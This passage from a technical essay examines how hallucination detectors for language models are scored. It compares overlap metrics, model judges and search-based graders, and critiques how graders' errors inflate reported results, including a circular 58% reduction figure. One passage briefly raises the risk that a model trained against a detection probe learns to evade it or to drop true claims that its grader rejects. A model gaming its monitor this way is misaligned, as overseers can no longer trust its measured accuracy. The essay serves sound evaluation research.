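With Mistral, perplexity had a correlation of −0.42 with length, so longer answers tended to have lower perplexity. Since ROUGE-L tends to label long answers hallucinated, high perplexity should have predicted those labels badly, yet the reported AUROC is 0.852. The researchers may have chosen the direction of each score after seeing which worked better. None of the 216 AUROC values in their full results for individual datasets is below 0.5, although a dozen are within 0.02 of it and some of those should have fallen below it by chance. If the researchers did choose directions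 this way, the 0.852 belongs to a detector that treats confidence as a sign of hallucination, which nobody would use in practice.

They also ran an experiment in which they repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open under ROUGE-L had risen from 0.852 to 0.964, although the answers contained no new information. This shows that length can raise the score, but it isn't a rescoring, because the answers changed. (The starting values match Perplexity's on two datasets but not on SQuAD, where one part of the paper gives 0.842 and another 0.516. Perplexity's average for Mistral is uncertain for the same reason.)

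Length can also be a real sign of error. Under the judge's labels, answer length still beat three of the six detectors with Llama and four with Mistral. Santilli and colleagues' length counts came last under their judges, possibly because they had asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for lengths to vary. Over the twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the best length measure beat semantic entropy once under the judge's labels, by less than a point, and tied with it once, so the claim that length measures rival or exceed semantic entropy is too strong.

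Human labels give better evidence that response length and hallucination are linked. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* used the human labels in RAGTruth. For Llama-2-13B, the share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than every uncertainty-based detector, but its average within each fifth was only 0.54 to 0.57. A longer response has more chances to be labeled hallucinated if a single unsupported span is enough for that label.

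Length can therefore score high even when the labels are good. Developers usually want to know whether a detector adds anything to a word count, and comparing answers of similar length helps to show this. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated and correct answers within length bins, after which length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. In the RAGTruth study, two detectors based on token probabilities kept an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 in every length group for Mistral, but fell close to or below chance for both Llama models.

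### What few-shot prompting changes

Janiak and colleagues repeated the comparison with a few-shot prompt containing five questions with one- or two-word answers. For Llama, the two graders gave similar results. Perplexity averaged 0.783 under ROUGE-L and 0.784 under the judge, and none of the six detectors moved by more than about three points. For Mistral, the gap between graders shrank for five of the six detectors, but some gaps remained large. Perplexity fell from 0.777 under ROUGE-L to 0.635 under the judge, and eRank from 0.830 to 0.697, while semantic entropy fell only from 0.750 to 0.732. The gap for length-normalised entropy grew from 4.6 points to 9.5.

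Mistral's accuracy on the questions suggests why. On NQ-Open, the examples raised it from 7.8% to 20.9% under ROUGE-L, but under the judge it fell from 39.0% to 35.8%. Mistral had probably learned to answer in the format of the references without getting more questions right.

The examples also increased Llama's refusals on NQ-Open from 139 to 692. Refusals then made up about 27% of the answers the judge labeled as hallucinated. A sentence explaining that the model can't answer is longer than an answer like "Paris", so length measures may succeed in this setting partly by detecting refusals.

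### How far the judge can stand in for people

To compare the graders, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The published precision, recall and agreement figures fit the following counts:

| Grader | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Precision | Recall | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 67 | 24 | 3 | 106 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
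| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 | 3 | 30 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The judge was clearly closer to the people. Both graders found nearly all the hallucinations, and ROUGE-L's trouble was that it also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers. (One passage in the paper describes ROUGE-L as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which is the wrong way round. The abstract has it right.)

The size of the gap is harder to generalise. Janiak and colleagues chose answers on which the graders disagreed, to study ROUGE-L's failures. The sample must also include other answers, because by these counts the graders agreed on at least 70 of the 200. But if disagreements were more common in the sample than in the full set, the sample would overstate both graders' error rates on ordinary answers.

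The judge also makes labeling errors. It flagged 24 correct answers as hallucinations and missed three actual hallucinations, so, like ROUGE-L, it errs mostly by flagging correct answers. Its prompt contains four graded examples but no rule for added details. One example shows a right answer with a true addition being accepted, but none shows how to grade a right answer with a false addition, such as "Melbourne, the capital of Tasmania".

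The human check also covered only one model on one set of questions with short reference answers. Judges in Valjakka and colleagues' study agreed less with people on longer answers, which are also where ROUGE-L and the judge differ most. Santilli and colleagues had a larger sample, 450 answers with four annotators each, but it also came from one model and questions with short reference answers. They told annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. High agreement with those annotators shows that a judge can recognise a reworded reference answer, but if the reference is wrong, the judge and the annotators will make the same mistake.

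The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, estimated that a detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of up to 0.04 when it is scored with a single judge. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little further. A fall of 27 points is far larger than this variation, but many of the gaps between detectors ranked next to each other are within it.

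### A procedure for fair rescoring

A rescoring isolates the effect of the labels only if nothing else changes. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, found that four detectors scored 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA with overlap-based labels, and blamed the labels. They may be right, since the labels gave small models an implausible accuracy of about 60%. But the questions and answers changed too, and the TriviaQA scores rest on only 12 correct answers from one model and five from the other. Relabelling the same TruthfulQA answers would separate the two explanations. A fair comparison could go as follows:

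1. Save the answers and give every grader the same text. A new prompt produces new answers and therefore a different experiment.
2. Save each detector's scores, and decide before looking at any labels whether a high score means hallucinated. Don't retrain a probe on the new labels, because that makes it a different detector.
3. Label every answer with both graders and treat refusals the same way. Drop an answer from both calculations if either grader fails to label it, and report how many were dropped.
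4. Include answer length as a detector, and repeat the comparison among answers of similar length.
5. For each detector, calculate the change in AUROC, Δ = AUROC(scores, judge labels) − AUROC(scores, overlap labels), and report it in points alongside both original values.
6. Draw the questions again at random with replacement, say 1,000 times, and recalculate both AUROCs on each draw. The middle 95% of the resulting values of Δ gives an interval.
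7. Repeat the calculation with other judges, and check each judge against people on a random sample that includes long answers.

Using the same draw for both AUROCs matters because they are computed from the same answers and scores. An unusually easy draw is likely to raise both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the variation they share. Separate intervals for the two AUROCs can overlap even when the difference between the AUROCs is well established.

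The same method works for the gap between two detectors, which decides their ranking. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, Perplexity led semantic entropy by 1.6 points under ROUGE-L but trailed it by 14.5 under the judge, a change of 16.1 points. Janiak and colleagues report a single run without intervals, so checking how stable that change is would require the scores and labels for each answer.

When Ielanskyi and colleagues use several judges, they keep the detector's scores fixed, calculate the AUROC under each judge, and average the results. Averaging the labels first would give a different number. A second judge may change the hallucination rate without changing how detectors compare. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, a second judge found fewer hallucinations in long answers, but the detectors' results barely changed because both judges ranked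 the answers' quality similarly.

*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), which introduces a detector, labels the same responses twice, once using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5 and once using sentence similarity with a cut-off of 0.9. Santilli and colleagues found that both kinds of label depend heavily on the cut-off and often agree poorly with human judgements. Because the two sets share these weaknesses, one is of little use as a check on the other.

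Researchers should report results for every grader they tried, because choosing one afterwards can make a detector look better than it is. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable grader for each detector, Perplexity ranked in the top three in 44% of cases, up from 12.5% when they averaged several judges. Answer length, which isn't meant to be a detector, rose from 31% to 56%.

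## Comparing public labels with a laboratory's own search-based grader

Word overlap and reference-based judges both need a stored correct answer, which doesn't exist for long responses to open requests. For example, a model that describes a court case in detail may state dozens of names, dates and citations, and nobody has stored the correct value for each. Researchers who want to label such responses use a search-based grader instead.

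Two groups have labeled hallucinations for the same family of prompts with different graders. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and published the labels. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, made their own labels with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Features as Rewards*. Both groups trained probes on their labels. The stronger probes of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on one set of prompts, while Goodfire's reached 0.94. Almost everything else differed between the two studies too, so the gap can't be attributed to the grader alone.

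### How each group made its labels

The shared prompts are called LongFact++. The older LongFact set has 2,280 requests for factual detail, and Obeso and colleagues found that it often drew vague answers. They wrote a set ten times as large, which asks about narrow topics, notable people, landmark American court cases and research fields where the answer has to cite sources. LongFact++ contains only prompts, and each group ran its own models on them, so the two papers have no labelled answers in common.

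Obeso and colleagues had Claude check each answer in a single pass. Claude picked out names, dates, quantities and citations, searched for evidence, and labelled each span "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". It occasionally returned spans that were not in the answer, such as a claim about Accel Partners investing in Facebook, so the researchers' software discarded any span it could not match to the answer.

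Prasad and colleagues first had Gemini list everything in the answer that could be checked, without searching. Gemini then looked up the items in batches of ten, in two independent runs. If the runs disagreed on an item, its label became "Insufficient Information".

| Step | Public labels | Goodfire's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the answers | five open-weight models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B |
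| Sampling | one answer per prompt, low randomness, up to 2,048 tokens | four answers per prompt, higher randomness, up to 4,096 tokens |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4 with search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search for the verdicts only |
| Unit | mostly short entities | entities and longer claims |
| Votes | one run | two runs |
| "Insufficient Information" | hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| Human check of labels | 84% agreement on 50 spans | over 500 examples, no agreement rate |

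The rule for "Insufficient Information" alone can change the hallucination rate substantially. Gemini labelled 65.5% of about five million items as supported, 22.9% as not supported and 11.6% as undecided. Prasad and colleagues count only the unsupported items as hallucinated, a rate of 22.9%. Obeso and colleagues' rule also counts the undecided items, so the same verdicts would give 34.5%.

The instructions also set different standards for small errors. Obeso and colleagues told Claude to look for things the model had plainly made up and to ignore technicalities, while Prasad and colleagues told Gemini to verify exact dates, numbers and names. Suppose an answer says that an obscure chemist was born in Leeds in 1931, but the correct year is 1932. Claude might dismiss the error as a technicality, while Gemini should reject the claim. If a search finds nothing about the chemist, both graders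 should answer "Insufficient Information", which counts as a hallucination in the public labels but as acceptable in Goodfire's. The two sets of labels can therefore disagree in either direction even when both graders follow their instructions.

### The audit of the public labels

Obeso and colleagues had a person look up 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing Claude's labels. The person agreed with Claude on 42 of them (84%). Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 71% to 92%. The figure also doesn't show whether Claude's errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The check covered only spans that Claude had extracted, so it could not find errors that Claude had overlooked.

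A second test used planted errors. The researchers had a language model reword Wikipedia passages as conversation, then had a model insert specific mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation. Claude caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) planted across 100 texts. It also flagged 15.8% of the spans it extracted from the unaltered text.

Claude missed the 175 errors because it never extracted them. Whenever it did extract a span that coincided with a planted error, it labelled the span hallucinated. Obeso and colleagues calculate AUROC over extracted spans only, so the overlooked errors are absent from the test rather than mislabelled in it. The AUROC therefore doesn't measure how a detector handles the kinds of error that Claude overlooks.

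In training, the same errors do become wrong labels, because the researchers treat text outside the extracted spans as correct. They reduce the effect of these labels by weighting tokens inside a span ten times as heavily as tokens outside one.

False alarms enter the test and will distort the AUROC. The false alarm rate in real answers may be higher than 15.8%, because claims taken from Wikipedia are easy to look up and LongFact++ covers much more obscure material. Claude's instructions were to choose "Insufficient Information" for specific or obscure claims that it could not confirm, and that label counts as hallucinated. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may do worse on natural text than on the test with planted errors.

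Obscurity could also inflate a probe's score, much as answer length did for the detectors scored against ROUGE-L. A model is probably less certain about an obscure fact, and a probe that reads the model's activations may pick up that uncertainty. Claude, the grader, is also less likely to find a source for such a fact. The probe and the grader may therefore both call a true claim hallucinated, and the probe's error would count as a correct prediction. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Researchers could have people check a sample of true but obscure claims, then compare their verdicts with the labels and the probe's scores.

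### Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4

Obeso and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4, a larger model from the same company, label 224 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. They then scored two probes, one reading the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and the other those of Llama-3.3-70B, against both sets of labels:

| Probe | AUROC, Sonnet 4 labels | AUROC, Opus 4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.923 |
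| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.933 | 0.941 |

The probes' scores rose slightly with Opus as the grader, even though the probes were trained on Sonnet's labels. If they had mainly learned Sonnet's quirks, their scores should have fallen. The result is good evidence against that possibility, and it suggests that random errors by the smaller model did not account for the AUROC.

Obeso and colleagues suggest that the small rise reflects better labels from a more capable model. That is plausible, but Opus may also have extracted a different and easier set of spans, because the grader normally both chooses and labels the spans. The researchers don't report whether the two models labelled the same spans or how often their labels agreed, and similar AUROCs can come from labels that disagree on many items. The rise may also be noise, since the results have no confidence intervals. With Sonnet's labels, the Llama-3.1-8B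 probe scored 0.910 on these 224 answers and 0.894 to 0.904 on the two larger test sets, so the choice of answers mattered about as much as the choice of grader.

The two Claude models presumably share much of their training data, so the swap cannot reveal mistakes that both of them make. If neither can open a journal's paywalled archive, for example, both may reject the same genuine citations, and the AUROC would stay high under either set of labels. Swapping in a model from another company would be a harder test, though still not a complete one, because that model might rely on the same web pages. (Graders may also favour text from their own model family, but Llama wrote these answers.)

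The swap experiment also rescored only the probes, not the methods they had beaten. On LongFact answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe scored 0.90 under Sonnet's labels and semantic entropy scored 0.71. That 19-point gap would probably remain under a different grader, but the experiment doesn't show how it would change.

### Why the gap between 0.94 and 0.90 does not measure the grader

Obeso and colleagues' scores of 0.87 to 0.90 are for the original LongFact prompts, while Prasad and colleagues used LongFact++. On LongFact++, Obeso and colleagues' stronger probes scored 0.89 to 0.93, which nearly closes the gap between the two groups.

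Several other differences are large enough to explain what remains. Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. A LoRA probe adds small trainable adapters to the model itself, which makes it more flexible. Their results include comparisons in which only one or two things changed:

| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
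| Linear to LoRA probe, Llama-3.1-8B on LongFact | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact to LongFact++, LoRA probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.905 | 0.927 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B to probe on Llama-3.3-70B, same 224 answers | 0.910 | 0.933 |
| Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 labels, Llama-3.1-8B probe | 0.910 | 0.923 |

Changing the probe had the largest effect. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect using public labels for LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B, where a linear probe scored 0.902 and a small neural network scored 0.953. Prasad and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns which tokens in a span to focus on and combines activations from two layers of the model.

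Results also depend on which model wrote the answers. Obeso and colleagues tested each of their five probes on answers from all five models and found that every probe did better on answers from smaller models. They suggest that larger models state true facts that the probe's own model hasn't learned, so the probe wrongly flags them as fabricated. Prasad and colleagues tested a single model of intermediate size and sampled its answers with more randomness. Random sampling may produce errors that the model itself could identify as unlikely, which would make them easier to detect, but neither paper tests this.

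Another difference is that Obeso and colleagues report results on a test set, while Goodfire's 0.94 comes from validation data. AUROC on that data was the team's main criterion for choosing probes. The best scorer among several designs tends to owe part of its score to luck, so the chosen probe will usually do slightly worse on new data.

The grader may still have affected the score. For example, the published figures are consistent with Gemini's labels raising the score by five points while Gemma's answers lowered it by three, or with the reverse.

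### From validation to streaming use

Prasad and colleagues designed their probe to run while a model is writing, and they tested it that way. At a fixed threshold of 0.7, it had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 when the system inserted corrections into the answer during writing. When the system inserted no corrections, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61.

A recall of 0.56 is consistent with an AUROC of 0.94 because recall depends on the threshold, which the researchers did not tune for this evaluation.

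The task had also become harder. In validation, Gemini had already marked the spans and the probe only had to classify them. In streaming use, a separate localisation probe has to find the spans first. The probes were also trained on the original model's activations but applied to those of a model altered by further training. The validation prompts covered eight subject areas, including science, history and geography, while the test prompts covered only biography, medicine, law and citations. Recall is the more useful number for estimating how many hallucinations will get through, because hallucinations that the localisation probe misses count against it.

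The precision figure depends on an extra round of grading. If the probe flags a passage that doesn't overlap with one Gemini labelled "Not Supported", a model judge with web search checks it again. If the judge rejects the claim, the detection counts as correct. This sensibly credits the probe for real errors that Gemini missed. However, the researchers don't recheck detections that do overlap with Gemini's "Not Supported" labels, so the extra round can raise precision but not lower it. They also don't add the newly found errors to the hallucinations used to calculate recall.

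### A 58% reduction measured by the same grader

Prasad and colleagues trained the probes in order to change the model. When the classification probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's verdicts about earlier retractions and corrections, score the model's response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring responses. In use, the system samples 32 responses to each flagged claim, selects one with the help of the same two probes, and inserts it into the answer before the model continues.

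The paper reports that the full system hallucinates 58% less than the original model. Let H₀ be the number of hallucinations per answer from the original model, H the number from the new system before any credit for repairs, C the number of those that the probe catches, r the share of caught ones that the model repairs, and A the number of correct claims that the system wrongly changes. Then

reduction = 1 − (H − r·C + A)/H₀.

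In one of the three training runs, H₀ was 17.46, H was 9.44, C was 5.23, r was 0.59 and A was 0.97, which gives

1 − (9.44 − 3.08 + 0.97)/17.46 = 1 − 7.33/17.46 = 0.58.

Over the three runs, about 10 points of the reduction came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 came from the effect of inserted corrections on the text after them, and 13 from the repairs themselves.

Gemini's verdicts determine every quantity in the formula: how many claims are false in each set of answers, which of the probe's detections are real, and which responses count as repairs. Gemini also supplied the labels used to train the probes that chose what to correct and to reward the model for how it made the corrections. An evaluation is circular to the extent that the same source supplies the labels for both training and scoring.

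Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are "internally consistent by construction", because the evaluation reuses the prompts and tools that produced the training data. This consistency makes the two models easier to compare. If Claude had graded the original model and Gemini the new one, part of the 58% might have come from the change of grader. But a grader can also be consistently wrong, and a system trained on its labels may learn to avoid whatever the grader rejects, including true claims.

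Suppose the model writes a true but obscure claim and Gemini labels it "Not Supported". A probe trained on such labels flags the claim, and the model retracts it. Gemini then counts the retraction as a repaired hallucination, although the answer has lost a true statement. The new system has no safeguard against this, because in the run above it changed all the correct claims that the probe wrongly flagged. The original model kept 29% to 44% of them.

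The grader's errors do little harm to a before-and-after comparison if they are as common after training as before it, but they can distort the comparison if training changes how common they are. To illustrate with invented error shares, suppose that one in ten of the claims Gemini labels as hallucinations is in fact true, in both sets of answers, and that the system treats these claims like the others it flags. Some apparent repairs then become damage, but the starting count of hallucinations falls as well, so the reduction in the worked example drops only from 58% to 54%. Now suppose that three in ten were true in the original model's answers and one in ten in the new system's, because training had taught the model to leave out the kind of true claim that Gemini tends to reject. The real reduction would then be 41%.

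A model trained against a probe might learn to evade detection instead of improving, so the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training. Gemini's verdicts suggest that this worked. Without the selection among 32 responses, Gemini judged that the original model fixed about 4% of the hallucinations that the probe detected, and the trained model about 17%. But the probes were themselves trained on Gemini's labels, so this comparison does not address cases in which Gemini is wrong.

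The grading of repairs also depends on Gemini's earlier verdict. Gemini's instructions describe the flagged claim as an inaccuracy that it caught earlier, supply its notes on why the claim is false, and direct it to concentrate on the model's response. Gemini still has to search for evidence about the response, but nothing prompts it to reconsider the first verdict, so it can easily carry over a mistake. Some of its judgments are debatable. In one published example, the model corrected a claim about an invented perfumer at the Brazilian cosmetics company Natura and added that Natura's fragrances do not come from a single identifiable perfumer. Gemini found in its search that the company has a prominent in-house perfumer but still accepted the correction as a full fix. A stricter grader could have called the added statement a new error.

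To check that training had not spoiled the answers in some other way, the researchers had Gemini choose between answers from the original and trained models. It chose the trained model's 508 times out of 999, but using Gemini as the judge makes this check less independent than it looks. The trained model also did about as well as the original on standard benchmarks, which do not rely on Gemini but test general ability rather than the accuracy of long answers.

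The researchers answer the charge of circularity with a manual audit, described in an appendix. During the project, they checked more than 500 randomly sampled examples from both the labelling of claims and the grading of repairs. For each one, they repeated the verification with their own web searches and judged whether the span was well formed and whether the label and Gemini's reasoning fitted the context.

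This is the right kind of evidence because it uses a source other than Gemini, and the sample is ten times the size of Obeso and colleagues'. But the paper gives no agreement rate or error count, so readers cannot tell whether the auditors overturned 1% of the labels or 20%. The description also suggests that the auditors could see Gemini's label and reasoning. The project's methods changed while the checks were running, so some checks may apply to earlier versions of the grader. If 500 blind checks of the final labels had shown the same 84% agreement that Obeso and colleagues found, the 95% interval would have been about 81% to 87%, narrow enough to be useful.

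### A design that would isolate the grader

A limited search found no study that scores the same detector under both the public LongFact++ labels and labels from a laboratory's own grader. Valjakka and colleagues compared graders with people but did not score a detector under each grader. Obeso and colleagues scored the same probes with labels from Sonnet and then from Opus, but these graders belong to the same model family. The researchers changed only the test labels, so their comparison does not measure how a grader affects a probe through its training labels.

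Separating these effects takes a crossed design. Both graders label the same spans in the same answers. The researchers then train one probe on Claude's labels and an identical one on Gemini's, and test each probe against both sets of labels, on answers to prompts that neither probe has seen. The result is four AUROCs. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Training labels | Tested on Claude's labels | Tested on Gemini's labels |
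|---|---|---|
| Claude's | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemini's | 0.84 | 0.91 |

If each laboratory trained and tested a probe on its own labels, the published AUROC would be 0.91 with Gemini's labels and 0.88 with Claude's. Of this 0.03 difference, 0.02 comes from the test labels and 0.01 from the training labels. Averaged over the two probes, AUROC is 0.88 on Gemini's test labels and 0.86 on Claude's. Averaged over the two sets of test labels, it is 0.875 for the probe trained on Gemini's labels and 0.865 for the one trained on Claude's.

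The probes' average AUROC is 0.895 when the training and test labels come from the same grader, and 0.845 when they come from different graders. This difference of 0.05 would be a direct sign of circular evaluation, but readers could not calculate it from published scores that always use the same grader for both sets of labels.

The table can't show which grader is closer to the truth. To find out, people have to check a random subset of the test spans against outside evidence, without seeing either grader's labels. Suppose the probe trained on Claude's labels scores 0.86 against the human labels, and the one trained on Gemini's scores 0.84. The Gemini-trained probe, which has the best published score, would then be the worse of the two at finding false statements, and much of its 0.91 would reflect agreement with Gemini.

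Human checks are needed even if the four AUROCs are nearly equal, because errors that Claude and Gemini share could raise all four without creating a home advantage that would reveal the errors.

For a fair comparison, both graders need to label the same list of spans. Otherwise, a change in AUROC could come from the choice of spans. Goodfire's procedure already passes a finished list to its verification step, but Obeso and colleagues' single prompt would have to be split into extraction and verification. The shared list could reasonably combine everything that either grader extracts. People should also read some complete answers to find errors that neither grader extracted.

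The researchers should keep the three original classes in the data so that they can calculate the table twice, counting "Insufficient Information" first as hallucinated and then as acceptable. If the home advantage disappears when both sets of labels follow the same rule, it came from the rule rather than the models that applied it.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole answers, because claims within an answer are related. One invented court case can produce a false judge, a false date and a false ruling, and counting these as three independent errors would make the results look more certain than they are. Training each probe several times from different random starting points would show how much the scores vary when the labels stay the same.

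The cost of grading a sample is manageable. Prasad and colleagues put the price of Gemini's web search at $35 per thousand requests, so checking 10,000 claims with one search each would cost $350 in search fees. A thorough grader will often search more than once, however, and human checking would cost far more per claim. Much of the material is already public, since Obeso and colleagues released their code and datasets, and Prasad and colleagues put full evaluated answers online.

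Testing the 58% reduction would be even simpler because it requires no new training. Another company's grader, or a group of people, could grade shuffled answers from the original model and the new system without knowing which produced each one. They would also have to check the claims that the system had retracted or corrected, because wrongly withdrawing a true claim would not show up as an error in the answer.

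## Testing a grader for systematic bias

A grader's errors can be random or systematic. Random errors change from one run to the next. Systematic errors recur, and may favour a label, a model or a style of writing. Each kind has its own test:

| Suspected error | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | grade the same answers several times | labels change between runs |
| Lean towards one label | subtract the human hallucination rate from the grader's, on the same answers | a difference well above or below zero |
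| Lean towards one model | measure false positives and misses separately for each model's answers | error rates that differ between models |
| Preference for its own family | have judges from several companies grade answers from all of them | judges score their own models higher than strictness and quality explain |
| Lean towards a style | reword or shorten answers without changing the claims at issue | labels change with the wording |
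| Failed search | grade the same claims again with the right source supplied | errors disappear |

The Parametric test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* asks short factual questions and averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each answer. Averaging steadies the score but doesn't remove the shift that random errors cause in a hallucination rate. If a judge flips 10% of labels at random, a true rate of 5% will be measured as 14% on average, whether the judge runs once or three times. Taking the majority label from three runs would lower the measured rate to about 7.5%, provided the errors in each run are independent. Neither method reveals or removes an error that recurs in every run.

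### Errors that favour one label

The signed difference between a grader's hallucination rate and the human rate is (FP − FN)/n, where n is the number of answers. Both versions of FACTS Grounding, which tests whether long responses keep to a supplied document, published enough about their judges to calculate it. The error rates in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* fit a human-labelled set of 62 ungrounded and 344 grounded responses. Those for the December 2025 revision fit 68 and 252. (Both papers treat grounded responses as the positives.)

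| Judge | Published | Ungrounded responses missed | Grounded responses flagged | Judge's rate | Human rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | January 2025 | 35 of 62 | 18 of 344 | 11.1% | 15.3% | −4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | 28 of 62 | 39 of 344 | 18.0% | 15.3% | +2.7 |
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 20 of 62 | 59 of 344 | 24.9% | 15.3% | +9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | December 2025 | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 23.4% | 21.3% | +2.2 |
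| GPT-5 | December 2025 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 35.9% | 21.3% | +14.7 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are clearly biased towards labelling responses "ungrounded". Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet use that label at close to the human rate, but only because their false alarms offset their misses, as GPT-5-nano's did on the Llama-3-8B answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded responses.

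The FACTS team chose its judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which penalises a judge that never flags anything. Accuracy would be a poor way to choose between these judges, because one that called every response grounded would have been right on 79% of the December set, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5.

### Judges that prefer their own family

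A judge that is lenient towards one company's models can change the ranking, while one that is equally strict with every model usually changes only the scores. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* found that judges rated their own outputs an average of 3.23% higher than those of other models.

The leaderboard's scores allow a separate check. This table gives the percentage of responses that each judge passed in January 2025, averaged over the public and private prompts, before the removal of evasive responses:

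| Responses from | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 73.3 | 85.0 |

Comparing a judge's score for itself with another judge's score for the same model would mix preference with strictness. GPT-4o passed about 15 points fewer responses than Gemini did, whoever wrote them. Averaging over the table avoids this, because every judge and every model appears once among the three self-assessments and twice among the other six scores. The self-assessments average 82.9 and the others 80.9, a preference of 2.0 points. (The paper's 3.23% may come from a different comparison.)

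The preference is 2.1 points on the public prompts and 1.9 on the private ones, but individual judges are less consistent between the two sets. GPT-4o ranked its own responses last of the three on the public prompts and first on the private ones.

These scores don't show that the judges were wrong, because a judge might recognise valid inferences in its own responses that the other judges reject. It might also accept unjustified inferences that it made when writing those responses. Human labels could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether a judge misses more ungrounded responses from its own family than from others. The published validation gives error rates for each judge but doesn't break them down by the model that wrote the responses.

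### How a search-based grader goes wrong

A grader that searches for evidence can also fail when the search misses the right source or returns a weak one that appears to support a false claim. If the search finds nothing, the grader may take that as proof that the claim is false.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026), a benchmark, documents several of these failures. Models answered difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming, followed by two further questions in the same conversation. Outside programming, they had to cite sources for factual claims. For each claim, the judge, GPT-5-mini, searched in up to five rounds, opened web pages and PDFs, and received the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then decided whether the cited source existed as described and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted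 as a hallucination.

In one example, the grader rejected a legal citation that a human annotator verified as genuine. The grader found the court's opinion online but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers in the citation. Insufficient search results were the most common cause of such disagreements about legal references.

Opening the full source helps a grader judge claims correctly. SAFE, the earlier search-based grader, reads only the short extracts in search results. Fan and colleagues attributed about half of SAFE's errors to insufficient context, among claims whose content their own judge graded correctly and SAFE did not. They also warn that an ambiguous extract can make a false claim look supported.

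The judge is instructed to label a claim a hallucination if it can't find the cited source or the citation is too vague to identify one, but not if the page exists and won't open. The same true claim could therefore get either label, depending on how the search failed.

Other graders have different rules for missing evidence. The FACTS team told the annotators checking its Parametric questions to mark an answer inaccurate if they found no support for it online. This rule does little harm when building a benchmark, because the team only corrects or discards the question. But a grader that applied it to models' answers would label a true answer a hallucination whenever it found no support online.

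Giving a grader the source evidence shows how much of its error comes from searching. In a hypothetical test, people verify that 100 claims are true and save the evidence. The grader rejects 20 of the claims after its own search, but only 5 when given the saved evidence. About 15 of the errors come from searching, and the other 5 from how the grader reads the evidence or applies the rule. The tester can also give the grader empty search results. If the grader labels most of the claims false instead of undecided, it is treating missing evidence as disproof.

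### What HalluHard's human checks establish

Two postgraduate students extracted and labelled the claims in ten responses to research questions, which took about ten hours. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of verdicts about whether the source supported the claim. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic graders with the students' consensus:

| Grader | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
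|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 99 claims on which the students had agreed. If so, HalluHard's judge agreed with the students about whether a claim was supported for 87 claims, the OpenAI model for 84 and SAFE for 81. A difference of three or six claims, all from ten responses, is weak evidence for ranking the graders. Leaving out the claims on which the students disagreed would also make all three graders look more accurate.

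In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those about references and 86% of those about content. Like TokenHD's raters, the reviewer assessed existing labels, which probably raised the agreement.

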